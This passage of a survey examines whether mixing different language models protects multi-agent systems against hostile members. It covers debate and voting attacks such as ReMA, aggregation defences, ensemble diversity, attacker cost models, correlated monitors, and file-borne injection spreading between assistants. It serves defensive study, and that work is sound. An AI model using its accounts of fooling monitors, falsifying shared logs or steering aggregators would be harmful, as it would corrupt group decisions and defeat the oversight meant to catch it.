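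The benefit depends on which member the attacker controls. If the attacker compromises a random member of a group with two Llamas and gpt-oss, the honest Llamas would be right about 60 percent of the time on average (⅔ × 73 + ⅓ × 34), compared with 40.6 percent in a group of three Llamas. If the attacker always chooses gpt-oss, the honest Llamas are right 34.2 percent of the time, which is worse than in the all-Llama group.

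### Stronger, or only different

In all of these experiments on MATH and GSM8K, the newcomer was better at the task than the agents it joined. In single-model panels, gpt-oss initially got 80.2 percent of the MATH problems right, compared with 75.9 percent for gpt-4.1 and 44.2 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. On GSM8K, Gemma-2B got 61.0 percent and Llama-1B got 37.7 percent. The study's additional controls vary the hostile agent's message or use a hostile copy of the defenders' model. None adds an honest, different model of equal strength, so the results can't show whether the newcomer helped because it was different or because it was better.

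*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, compared nine pairings of a receiving model and a different peer, six with a stronger peer and three with a weaker one. After the first exchange, an honest stronger peer raised the receivers' accuracy by 9.58 points on average over a same-model panel, and a weaker peer raised it by 0.49. A hostile stronger peer increased the share of right answers that turned wrong by 10.16 points, and a hostile weaker peer increased it by 0.36, which again makes the most helpful member the most attractive target.

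The gain was nearly proportional to the peer's lead in accuracy multiplied by reception, the probability that an agent that starts out wrong becomes right when its honest peer started out right. That product explains 99.5 percent of the variation in gains across the nine pairings, compared with 77.6 percent for the lead alone. The fit is partly built in, since the researchers calculate reception and the gain from the same revised answers. A fairer test kept the receiving model, Qwen-7B, and changed only the peer. With Gemma-3-12B, which led by 9.1 points, the gain was 7.9 points. With gpt-oss, which led by 21.5 points, the gain was 16.9 points, compared with the 15.1 predicted from the reception measured with Gemma.

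Most receivers accepted correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Llama-3.1-70B adopted a right answer from gpt-oss in 71.0 percent of cases where it had started out wrong, and abandoned its own right answer in 30.9 percent of cases where gpt-oss was hostile. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 83.1 and 9.9 percent. Llama-1B was the exception, at 17.9 and 29.4 percent. A plausible reason is that checking a mathematical argument takes a more capable model than Llama-1B.

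A weaker peer can also change many of a model's answers without helping much overall. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, when Gemma-3-12B was wrong and the weaker Qwen-7B was right, Gemma switched to Qwen's answer 62.5 percent of the time. But Qwen's influence also led Gemma to abandon right answers, and the net gain was only 1.2 points.

In the closest test of difference as a defence, the follow-up also used a weaker, different model to help a group that already had a hostile member. It scored only the one remaining honest Gemma, so the newcomer's own answers could not improve the result. An honest Qwen raised that Gemma's accuracy by 5.0 points after the first exchange, but by the end the effect was −3.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −8.4 to 2.5. This single run on 300 questions suggests that a different but weaker model can help briefly, but there is no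 sign that the help lasts.

Another control tests strength without difference by adding a stronger model from the same family. Qwen-72B led Qwen-7B by 7.1 points and produced a gain of 3.4 points. Gemma, from another family, led by 9.1 points and produced a gain of 7.9. Gemma's gain was larger relative to its lead, which might be because its errors overlap less with Qwen's. The two peers' reception rates, 52.2 and 62.2 percent, are too uncertain to tell apart, so the researchers draw no conclusion about model families.

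The clearest evidence that difference itself helps comes from panels of similarly strong models. In the three panels that paired GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash or gpt-oss, the majority's best accuracy was 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than the best from a panel made up only of the stronger model. When the gap in strength was wide, the mixed panel did worse than the stronger model's own panel. A panel of two Llama-3.1-70B agents and gpt-oss peaked at 72.8 percent, while a panel of only gpt-oss reached 81.1 percent. A developer who can call the strong model directly may do better to skip the debate, which used a median of 62 times as many tokens as one call to the stronger model.

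*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 230 mixed teams of small open-weight models. Accuracy rose with the members' ability, from 75.6 percent for teams of three weak models to 93.7 percent for teams of three strong ones, but not with the number of model families. The mixed teams did recover from 63.7 percent of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for same-model teams. But nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In the main group of 80 three-model teams, a plain vote over nine independent answers from each team's models beat the debate by 1.04 points. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also found that mixed panels only occasionally beat the best same-model panel.

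Groups may hold a strong member back because they compromise. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams rank items for surviving a moon landing or a shipwreck, and gave one member the expert answer. Even when told who the expert was, the others tended to propose a middle position, and larger teams did worse. Compromising also protected the teams from a member told to sabotage the ranking, who barely affected it. A single hostile agent may have done so much more harm to the Llama panel because a mathematical answer, unlike a ranking, has no middle position to settle on.

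### Malicious models in four kinds of collaboration

A hostile prompt is a fairly weak way to corrupt a group member. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) made malicious models in four ways: by prompting, by altering the model's internal activity as it ran, by fine-tuning on bad answers, and by reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. They added one such model to a pool of five specialised versions of Qwen2.5-7B and tested the pool on ten benchmarks.

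The damage depended on how the models worked together. The largest average losses, relative to the system without the malicious model, were 35.0 and 21.7 percent for two routers, 7.1 percent when models gave one another feedback, and 4.8 percent for debate. A router can send an entire request to the malicious model, whereas the other models in a debate can disagree with it. Averaging the models' scores for each next word produced no overall loss. Merging the models' weights caused losses of up to 8.1 percent with one method and none with another, which adds a model only if it improves the result. Averaging scores and merging weights generally require models with the same architecture or the same way of dividing up text, so they allow less diversity.

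Yang and colleagues tested two defences for the routers and the text-based systems. The first relies on the system's own members, for example by having them vote to exclude suspicious models before they collaborate. The second uses an outside model to score the members' first answers and remove the lowest scorers. The defences restored 95.3 percent of the original performance on average, and using the outside model worked better than relying on the members. Recovery was weaker on CocoNot, a test of whether models refuse when they should, at about 89 percent on average and 75 percent in the worst case.

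These averages may overstate how well the defences catch attackers. On a coding benchmark, the feedback system scored 64.3 percent before the attack and up to 87.9 percent with a supervisor. Removing only the malicious model would have restored the score to 64.3 percent, so the supervisor was probably also dropping honest models that were bad at the task. Those gains can offset losses from attacks that the supervisor missed.

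The researchers repeated the GSM8K test with a pool of five different models, including Qwen, Llama, Olmo and Mistral. The table shows debate accuracy in both pools.

| Malicious model added | Qwen-only pool (%) | Mixed pool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 73.7 |
| Prompted | 61.1 | 67.3 |
| Altered internal activity | 65.9 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 69.3 | 77.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.6 | 78.9 |

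The model with altered internal activity lowered the mixed pool's accuracy by 19.6 points but didn't lower the Qwen-only pool's. In both pools, accuracy rose when the researchers added either of the two models they had trained to misbehave, so those models were evidently not very harmful on this task. Mixing models gave no protection against the most damaging member here, though one benchmark can't establish that mixing makes debate more fragile.

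## Voting across different models, and training them to fail differently

In a debate, a hostile agent can argue the others out of a correct answer. It can't do this if the agents answer separately and a fixed rule combines their answers. The simplest rule is to count votes, but this works only when answers can match exactly, as with a number or a yes or no. Ten agents that each summarise a contract will write ten different texts, even if all of them are right. Many systems therefore use another language model to merge the answers or pick one, and a hostile agent can try to mislead that model instead.

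### Choosing the answer that most others resemble

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, built an attack of this kind, called ReMA. It revises the hostile agents' answers over several rounds, using feedback from a simulated copy of the target system. In their tests, a manager agent gave each part of a task to a group of ten agents, and the attacker controlled two members of one group.

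DecentLLMs, one of the existing rules attacked, has several models grade every answer. An attacker with full knowledge of the system made it fail on 90 to 94 percent of tasks. When the manager simply summarised the answers, even an attacker who didn't know the rule, the manager's model or the honest agents' answers succeeded on 61 percent of news tasks.

Their defence, SecMAS, selects the answer most similar to those from a large enough part of the group. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SecMAS then compares every pair of vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. In a group of m agents, of which at most f are hostile, an answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 answers most like it, and SecMAS selects the answer with the highest score. With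 ten agents, at most two of them hostile, each score adds up six similarities. SecMAS adapts a method that Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017 for federated learning, in which many computers train one model together and some may send false updates.

Each answer has m − 1 others to compare with, so its score leaves out the f + 1 least similar. At most f answers are hostile, so an honest answer's score leaves out at least one honest answer, and every answer it counts is at least as similar as that one. Hostile agents therefore can't lower an honest answer's score by sending outlandish answers.

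SecMAS assumes that hostile agents are a minority of the group, which for ten agents means four at most. It also assumes that honest answers cluster closely around the correct one. If every honest answer has a similarity of more than 1 − ε to the correct answer, Wang and colleagues prove that the selected answer has a similarity of more than 1 − C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)).

This holds even if the selected answer comes from a hostile agent, because such an answer can win only by resembling several honest ones.

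The guarantee weakens quickly as honest answers spread out. With ten agents and a limit of two, C² is about 10.2. If every honest answer has a similarity above 0.99 to the correct one, the selected answer is guaranteed a similarity of at least 0.90. If the honest answers only exceed 0.95, that minimum drops to 0.49. With a limit of four, C² is 25, and the minimums are 0.75 and −0.25.

Real answers may be too varied for the theorem to help. Without any attack, SecMAS's final answers had an average similarity of about 0.78 to the reference answers. If the individual agents' answers were about that close, the formula would give a lower limit of −1.2, which guarantees nothing because cosine similarity can't be below −1. So the evidence for SecMAS comes mainly from its experiments.

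Wang and colleagues ran 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, and gave each agent a model drawn at random from six. They tailored the ReMA attack to SecMAS and let the attacker see the honest agents' answers, yet the attack succeeded on at most 2 percent of tasks in any field. SecMAS still held up well when 30 percent of the agents were hostile. Without an attack, its answers were about as good as those from the other rules.

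However, the attacks aimed for conspicuous errors, which are the easiest for a similarity rule to reject. When any wrong answer would do, ReMA scored an attempt higher the further it moved the result from the correct answer. When the attacker wanted a particular false answer, the researchers chose one that differed substantially from the truth. A payment instruction with one wrong digit in the account number could have nearly the same embedding as the correct instruction, and neither the theorem nor the experiments give much assurance against such an error. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed where honest answers vary in quality.

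### More models and more agents

ReMA succeeded less often when Wang and colleagues increased the number of models in the pool from two to eight. The attacker in this test knew the combining rule but could not see the honest agents' answers, so it had to guess them when preparing its attack. More models probably made the answers harder to guess. This benefit of diversity is separate from the benefit of having models with different flaws, and it may shrink if the attacker can observe the group. The experiment also varied the number of models, not how much their failures overlapped, so the results don't establish which kind of difference helped.

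With one hostile agent in every five, the attack became slightly less successful as groups grew from five to 20 agents. When the attacker controlled the only agent, the attack always worked.

A developer must choose the limit f without knowing how many agents are hostile. When two agents were hostile, SecMAS was vulnerable with a limit of one, but with limits from two to four it resisted the attack and its ordinary performance hardly changed. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest setting the limit as high as the group allows, at m/2 − 1.

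### When agreement is misleading

That advice can backfire if some agents share a flaw. Suppose a group has ten agents and a limit of four, so each score adds up four similarities. Every right answer has a similarity of 0.3 to every wrong one. Agents running copies of one model write nearly the same text, with a similarity of 0.98, while agents running different models that reach the same conclusion have a similarity of 0.75.

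| Right answers | Wrong answers | Score of a right answer | Score of a wrong answer | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, from different models | Four, from copies of one model | 3.00 | 3.24 | Wrong |
| Six, from copies of one model | Four, from copies of another | 3.92 | 3.24 | Right |
| One | Nine, from different models | 1.20 | 3.00 | Wrong |

In the first row, a simple count of conclusions would give the right answer by six votes to four. SecMAS selects the wrong answer because the four copies give more similar answers than the six honest models do. An attacker can cause this without controlling any agent, because one forged document that fools the shared model can fool all four copies. This result does not contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee when honest answers vary this much.

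Lowering the limit to two would fix this case. Each score would then add up six similarities, and since each copy has fewer than six other copies, its score would have to include similarities to answers that are not copies. A right answer would score 4.05 and a wrong one 3.84. The safest setting therefore depends on how much the honest answers vary, as well as on how many agents might be hostile.

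The second row shows the advantage of uniform agents, whose honest answers form a tight cluster that a minority can't easily beat. But if an attack works on the model behind those six agents, the tight cluster will be wrong and the rule will select it. In the third row, perhaps only one agent checked the original record, and the rule can't distinguish its answer from a hostile outlier.

A developer can reduce these problems by limiting how many agents run on the same model, so that copies can't form a large cluster. Where a task has a short conclusion, such as a name or an amount, comparing only the conclusions would keep differences in wording from affecting the result. It would also expose the payment instruction with a wrong digit. Neither step would prevent the system from rejecting the lone correct agent's answer in the third row. To prevent that, the system would have to examine the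 evidence behind a minority answer before rejecting it.

### Claims to tolerate a hostile majority

A voting rule that uses only the agents' answers can't reliably overcome a hostile majority, because a six-to-four split looks the same whether the six are honest or lying. One method reportedly succeeds against a hostile majority by also using the agents' past performance, and another by also using their confidence.

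In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) give each agent a weight that changes with its record. After each question, a judge rates the group's answer with a reward r, from −1 for a misleading answer to 1 for a good one. The system estimates each agent's contribution s to that answer and multiplies the agent's weight by 1 + ηsr, where η sets how fast weights change. If η is 0.5 and an agent's contribution is 0.4, an answer rated −1 cuts that agent's weight by 20 percent.

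For agents that do not communicate, the researchers measure each agent's contribution by its Shapley value, a game theory term for the average amount its answer adds to the reward across all the subgroups it could join. If the agents communicate, calculating Shapley values would require a separate discussion for every subgroup, so a language model reads the exchange and estimates the contributions instead.

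In the main tests, three of five agents had instructions to inject subtle errors. The weights raised accuracy in nearly every comparison with a coordinator that did not see them. Accuracy rose from 23 to 43 percent for Llama 3.2 agents on grade-school maths problems, for example, but fell by 7 points in one test with Mistral agents. On a set of multiple-choice maths and statistics questions, accuracy stayed near 31 percent whether one, two, three or four of the five agents were hostile. Guessing would score about 25 percent on these four-option questions, which makes that stability less impressive.

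Plain majority voting did better than credibility weights on the grade-school problems, despite the hostile majority. The agents had talked before voting, and some hostile ones had switched to the correct answer, either because honest agents persuaded them or to avoid exposure. These were weak attackers, so withstanding a majority of them is not strong evidence that a system would withstand determined ones. An attacker could also have its agent behave well until it earned a high credibility weight, then use that weight to sway the vote on one important question.

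The method also relies heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the small Llama 3.2 model as judge, the best system's accuracy on the grade-school problems fell by 54 percent. On a coding benchmark, even GPT-4o mini judged too poorly for the weights to help. They concede that if a more capable judge is available, giving it the task directly might work better.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the second method, confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT). Classical methods for reaching agreement between computers work only if fewer than a third of the computers are faulty. The paper reports that CP-WBFT succeeded with six faulty agents out of seven.

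Each agent first gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then adopts a connected agent's answer if that agent is more confident. The system selects the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. In one version, agents state their own confidence, and in the other, a simple trained classifier estimates it from the model's internal activity while it answers.

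With every agent connected to every other, the version that reads internal activity answered all ten maths questions and all ten safety questions correctly. The version that relies on stated confidence got nine of the maths questions and three of the safety questions right. But the six "malicious" agents were just weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo in one version and Llama 3 in the other, and Zheng and colleagues picked questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. The experiment shows that a confidence signal can find one capable agent among six mistaken ones, but not that the signal would withstand deliberate deception.

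Averaging confidence can make a single hostile agent more dangerous. If nine honest agents agree with an average confidence of 0.90, one hostile agent with a confidence of 1.00 wins. Wang and colleagues tested both versions against ReMA with two hostile agents out of ten. An attack prepared for the internal-activity version succeeded 94 percent of the time against the stated-confidence version, and the reverse succeeded 83 percent of the time. The rule therefore failed against a small hostile minority, although it had handled a majority of weak but honest agents.

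### Mixed and identical safety classifiers

None of these tests compares a mixed group with identical agents under one fixed voting rule. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for a narrower task, in which three small models vote on whether another model's response is harmful. It compares all 20 possible trios from six models with three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, using the same prompt and majority rule for every trio. The responses came from five target models answering 5,000 prompts, and a much larger Qwen model supplied the reference labels.

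The table gives percentages. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, recall is the share of harmful responses that the trio flags, and a false alarm is a flag on a harmless response. The mixed figures are medians over the 20 trios.

| Target model | Precision, mixed | Precision, identical | Recall, mixed | Recall, identical | False alarms, mixed | False alarms, identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
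| GLM-4-9B | 52.5 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 49.6 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| GLM-4-32B | 28.7 | 23.6 | 41.4 | 51.4 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| phi-4 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 21.6 | 30.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.1 | 32.8 | 49.5 | 37.9 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0 | 34.0 | 68.2 | 36.6 | 12.9 | 4.8 |

Mixing models mostly changed how strict the trios were. On the first three targets, the typical mixed trio raised fewer false alarms than the identical trio but missed more harmful responses. On the two Qwen targets, it caught more harmful responses but raised more than twice as many false alarms. The F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was clearly higher for the mixed trios on Qwen3.5-9B, nearly equal on GLM-4-32B and lower on the other three. A defender who mainly wants to stop harmful responses would have done better with the identical trio on three of the five targets.

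The comparison can't fully separate the effect of using different models from the effect of using stronger ones, because Llama was the only model that Chen and colleagues tested as a group of three copies. Testing three copies of each of the other five models would show whether a mixed group does better than the average of its members.

One of their examples does show the expected benefit of diversity. All three Llama judges passed a story that the reference model had labelled harmful, in which girls taunt and humiliate a boy. In a mixed trio, Llama passed the story again, but Qwen and Gemma outvoted it. Chen and colleagues also found that the more judges flagged a response, the more likely it was to be harmful, with the sharpest increase between one vote and two. A developer could use such disagreements to choose which responses to review more closely.

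### Training image classifiers to fail differently

All these rules use the models without changing them. A more ambitious approach trains several models together so that they fail on different inputs. Researchers developed this approach for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing an image's pixels very slightly.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*. An image classifier assigns a probability to every label. ADP lets each network give the correct label a high probability, but rewards the networks for distributing the rest over different wrong labels. It also rewards high entropy in the networks' average prediction, meaning that the probabilities are more spread out. If one network's second choice for a picture of a cat is "dog" and another's is "frog", an attack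 that makes the first network answer "dog" should be less likely to make the second network do the same.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked on the direction of the attack instead. A network's loss measures how wrong its answer is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the pixel changes that raise it fastest. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of two networks, and θ the angle between them. If an attacker moves the image a small distance ε along g_A, then network B's loss rises by approximately

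ε‖g_B‖ cos θ,

where ‖g_B‖ is the length of B's gradient. If the gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the attack built for A works as well on B as a direct attack of the same size. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the attack has almost no effect on B. The method adds a gradient alignment loss (GAL) to training, which penalises networks whose gradients point in similar directions.

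*DVERGE* (Huanrui Yang, Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains each network to resist the misleading patterns that fool the others. The method makes small changes to a picture of, say, a cat until one network's internal representation of it resembles that of a dog. It then trains the other networks to keep labelling the altered picture as a cat.

*TRS* (Zhuolin Yang, Linyi Li and colleagues, 2021) addresses a gap in the gradient argument. The formula above holds only for small steps, because gradients change as the image changes. If B's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, B's loss can rise by as much as ε‖g_B‖ cos θ + βε²/2. Suppose ‖g_B‖ is 2, ε is 0.5 and cos θ is 0.1. The first term is then 0.1. The second term is 0.125 if β is 1, but 1.0 if β is 8, which is as large as the first term would be if the gradients were perfectly aligned. *TRS* therefore trains the networks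 to have both dissimilar gradients and smooth losses, and proves limits on transfer that depend on both.

### What adaptive attacks did to these defences

Reducing transfer makes it harder to reuse an attack, but an attacker who knows all the networks can design one for the whole group. Suppose two networks have gradients of equal length at right angles. A step midway between them raises each network's loss 0.71 times (cos 45°) as much as a step of the same length along that network's own gradient. The attacker can make up the difference with a step 1.41 times as long. For n networks with equal-length gradients at right angles to each other, the step must be √n times as long, so four networks only double it. Low transfer between pairs of models can therefore make a group look more resistant to a joint attack than it is. This is also why systemic adversarial robustness counts attacks on the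 pool as a whole.

In *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (2017), Warren He, James Wei and colleagues found that combining different defences gave little protection against an attacker who took all of them into account. They attacked three combinations: a pair of methods for simplifying images, a set of classifiers that specialise in different groups of labels, and three unrelated detectors of altered images. Such an attacker could fool each combination with small changes to the image.

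In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later circumvented ADP as well, as one of 13 published defences. Standard attacks with better settings removed most of its reported protection. The original tests had stopped searching too early, and some of the apparent diversity had only made attacks slower to find.

This history is a reason for caution about methods that have been tested only against their designers' own attacks. SecMAS has at least been tested against an attack tailored to it, but the team that designed SecMAS also designed the attack.

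### How much difference one dataset allows

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study the problem mathematically, without an attacker. They ask whether several banks can train loan classifiers on one shared dataset so that every classifier is accurate but a qualified applicant is rarely rejected by all of them. They call it a conjunctive error when every classifier is wrong about the same person.

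Whether adding more classifiers helps depends on where the errors come from. Suppose 1 percent of people belong to a group of unusual but qualified applicants. A dataset of 100 people has a 37 percent chance of including none of them. All the classifiers may then reject such applicants, because the data contains no evidence that they are qualified, and training more classifiers on the same data won't help. A larger dataset makes this less likely, since the chance of including none of them falls to 5 percent with 300 people and 0.7 percent with 500. More generally, lowering the probability of a conjunctive error (one that every classifier makes) on a particular input to γ can provably require a dataset larger by a factor that grows with log(1/γ).

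Other errors come from the random choices made during training, and repeated runs on the same data can reduce these. The proof uses a property called replicability, which means that a method given the same random seed usually makes the same prediction even when the dataset changes. The method's errors therefore depend mostly on the seed, so training again with a new seed gives another chance of being right.

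Let q be the probability that one training run gets a given input wrong, and let ρ be the probability that two datasets lead to different predictions with the same seed. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of datasets, the probability that k runs all get the input wrong is at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ. With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and three runs, this bound is 0.3³, or 0.027.

In this example, the bound may not hold for up to 10 percent of datasets. If all three runs failed on those, the overall probability of joint failure could be as high as 0.124, which is no better than the 0.1 for a single run. Lowering ρ to 0.0001 would reduce the overall limit to about 0.02, but it would take at least thousands of times as much data, because the data needed for replicability grows roughly with 1/ρ² or faster.

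Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to give each classifier its own part of a larger dataset, unless replicability is needed for another reason. If three classifiers are trained on independent data and each is wrong about an input with probability 0.1, all three are wrong about it with probability 0.001. They also point to a result that two classifiers trained on separate halves of a fixed dataset can have a better guarantee against both being wrong than one classifier trained on the whole dataset has against being wrong.

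The replicability bound requires that a single run be right more often than not. Accurate training ensures this for most inputs but not all, and an attacker can search for the others. The results cover only classifiers with two possible outputs. The researchers leave text generation and models that share pretrained components to future work.

In language models, the attacks that shared safety data leaves out are still a plausible counterpart to the missing group. Training with new seeds may change some weaknesses, but in Chang and colleagues' experiment the most effective jailbreaks worked nearly as well on separately trained models.

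### Whether anyone has tried this on language-model agents

ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS were designed for image classifiers, and apparently no one has published a test of any of them on a group of language-model agents. They would be hard to adapt. GAL and TRS compare gradients for small, continuous changes to an image, whereas an attacker changes text one discrete piece at a time. ADP separates the probabilities of a fixed list of wrong labels, but a language model can give too many different wrong answers to list. Training models jointly also requires access to their weights, which rules out mixing closed models from different companies.

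DVERGE's central idea would be the easiest to adapt. A developer could collect attacks that fool one open-weight agent, train the others to resist them, and repeat this for each agent in turn. The right comparison would be a second group given the same total amount of training, but with every agent trained on all the attacks. If the agents in the first group failed together less often against new attacks designed for the whole group, training for difference would have added protection beyond uniform hardening.

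## What a rational attacker targets, and how to divide a defence budget

A developer with a fixed defence budget has to divide it between making agents different from one another and making each one harder to break. The best split depends partly on what an attacker would target. An attacker after a quick profit may choose the agent that is easiest to fool, while another may spend months attacking a component that many agents share, such as their base model, because one success then affects every agent that uses it.

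### When the shared component is the better target

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models this choice by comparing two payoffs. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity.

Suppose K agents share a component. A strike on it does harm M to each agent, costs the attacker Cₛ to prepare, and carries an expected penalty P, which reflects the chance of getting caught. A strike on a single weak agent costs C_w and does harm v, however many other agents there are. The penalty for that smaller attack is negligible. If λ is the value the attacker places on a unit of harm, the shared component is the better target when

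λMK − Cₛ − P > λv − C_w.

Only the left side grows with K. Solving for K gives the threshold

K* = (Cₛ + P − C_w + λv) / (λM),

which agrees with the one Nagaraj and Lee derive.

For example, suppose an attack on the shared component costs $200,000 to prepare, carries an expected penalty of $100,000, and earns the attacker $10,000 per agent. Attacking the weak agent costs $10,000 and earns $30,000. The threshold is (200 + 100 − 10 + 30) / 10 = 32 agents. With 32 agents, either attack nets the attacker $20,000. The table shows the threshold when one part of the example changes.

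| Change | Threshold K* |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| Attacking the shared component costs $400,000 | 52 |
| Attacking the shared component costs $50,000 | 17 |
| Attacking the weak agent costs $30,000 | 30 |
| Attacker values harm ten times as much and fears no penalty | 4.9 |

Hardening the weak agent makes the shared component relatively more attractive, so the threshold falls slightly. The formula omits the option of not attacking, so it shows the threshold continuing to fall as the weak agent gets stronger. But attacking the weak agent is no longer profitable at a cost of $30,000, and hardening it further won't make a profit-seeking attacker switch to a shared component that also loses money.

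Diversity works here by reducing what an attacker gains from a single attack. If 40 agents run on one model, the shared attack earns a profit of $100,000. If the developer splits them evenly between two models and the attack works on only one, it loses $100,000, and the attacker targets the weak agent instead. But K is the number of agents that one attack can break, and the split may not reduce K much because separately built models often share flaws. If the attacker can adapt the attack to the second model for an extra $50,000, breaking all 40 agents still earns $50,000, which is more than the weak agent is worth. The split protects the shared models only if the adaptation costs more than $80,000.

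In Nagaraj and Lee's examples, the threshold is 35.8 agents for a profit-seeking attacker and 4.7 for one who mainly wants to cause disruption. They stress that their parameters are illustrative, so these numbers show the direction of the effect, not the size at which a real system becomes a target.

The difference between the two attackers also makes past incidents a poor guide to risk. Nagaraj and Lee consider a case where 5 percent of attackers want maximum damage and succeed against the shared component 80 percent of the time, so 4 percent of attacks are catastrophic. All other attacks do limited harm. A company that estimated its risk from the other 96 percent would learn almost nothing about the catastrophic attacks.

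### Why adding monitors can stop helping

Shared weaknesses also limit the value of monitors, the programs or agents that watch other agents for signs of an attack. Suppose N monitors each estimate how suspicious an action is, and the defender averages their estimates. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two monitors have correlation r. The average combines N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, so its variance is

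[Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ²(r + (1 − r)/N).

Adding monitors shrinks the second term but not the first. If σ² is 1 and r is 0.3, the variance falls from 1 with one monitor to 0.44 with five and 0.335 with twenty, and it never drops below 0.3. Four monitors with uncorrelated errors reach 0.25, which is lower than any number of the correlated monitors can reach. In general, monitors whose errors have correlation r can't do better than 1/r independent monitors.

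Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that all read the same activity log. An attacker who falsifies the log fools all five. Monitors can also share a gap in what they measure. A compromised coding agent might make its usual number of deletions, but in the main code instead of a test branch. Any number of monitors that only count deletions would miss the change, whereas one that checked what the agent was deleting could catch it. Useful diversity therefore includes differences in what the monitors observe, as well as in the models they run on. Staggering the monitors' checks shortens the time between checks, but it does not remove an error that is present at every check.

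If some monitors may be hostile, the defender can take the median of their estimates instead of the average. The median withstands hostile monitors as long as they make up less than half of the group. However, in a large group with independent, normally distributed errors, the median's variance is about 57 percent higher than the average's, so detecting an attack takes longer.

### How differences slow the spread of an attack

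Some attacks pass from one agent to the next. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that never communicate directly but whose users exchange files. In these simulations, malicious content from one file could persist in an assistant's memory, reappear in files the assistant wrote, and reach other assistants that read them. In the larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the content reached 60 to 80 percent of the assistants, through chains of up to eight.

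Whether an attack spreads widely depends on its branching ratio β, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. Nagaraj and Lee calculate it as the average number of connections per agent multiplied by the probability that the attack passes along a connection. If β is below 1, the attack dies out after reaching a few agents. If β is above 1, it can reach a share S of a large, randomly connected system, where

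S = 1 − e^(−βS).

Mixing models lowers β when an attack passes less easily between different models than between agents on the same model. Suppose each agent has ten connections, and an attack passes 20 percent of the time to an agent on the same model but 4 percent of the time to an agent on a different one. If two models are evenly mixed, each agent has five connections of each kind, so β is 5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.04 = 1.2.

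| Models in the system | β | Share reached if the attack takes hold |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.0 | 80% |
| Two | 1.2 | 31% |
| Three | 0.93 | Close to zero |

In the three-model system, an attacker would need to make the attack only about 8 percent better at passing along every connection to bring β above 1 again. Attackers can also choose where to start. In the one-model system, a fault that begins at a random agent takes hold 80 percent of the time, so it reaches 64 percent of the agents on average. An attacker who picks a well-connected starting point can reliably reach 80 percent.

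These figures are for an attack that works like a software exploit, which often fails on a different model. A compromised agent can also persuade others with a plausible request, and there is less reason to expect such a request to work on only one model. Nagaraj and Lee add persuasion to β as a second route. In their example, an attack by the technical route alone has a β of 0.8 and would die out, but persuasion adds 0.4, and the attack can then reach 31 percent of the agents. Adding the two values is correct only if a persuaded agent can spread the attack by both routes. If it can pass on only the request, the larger value determines whether the attack spreads, and in this example that value, 0.8, is below the threshold.

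There is little direct evidence on mixed systems. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tuned its attack separately for each model, which hints that the attack might spread less easily between different models, but the reported spread doesn't establish this. *Contagion Networks* (2026) found the opposite pattern for the preferences agents show when they judge answers. These preferences faded from one agent to the next in chains where every agent ran on DeepSeek, but grew stronger in every mixed configuration. Same-model agents amplified them only when every agent was connected to every other. The study was small and did not involve attacks, but it is a reason to test a mixed system before relying on it to slow an attack.

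Isolation doesn't depend on which models the agents use. Splitting the one-model system into four groups that can't communicate limits an attack that starts in one group to 20 percent of all agents. An attacker who can start in all four still reaches 80 percent, so the groups also need separate credentials and separate software sources.

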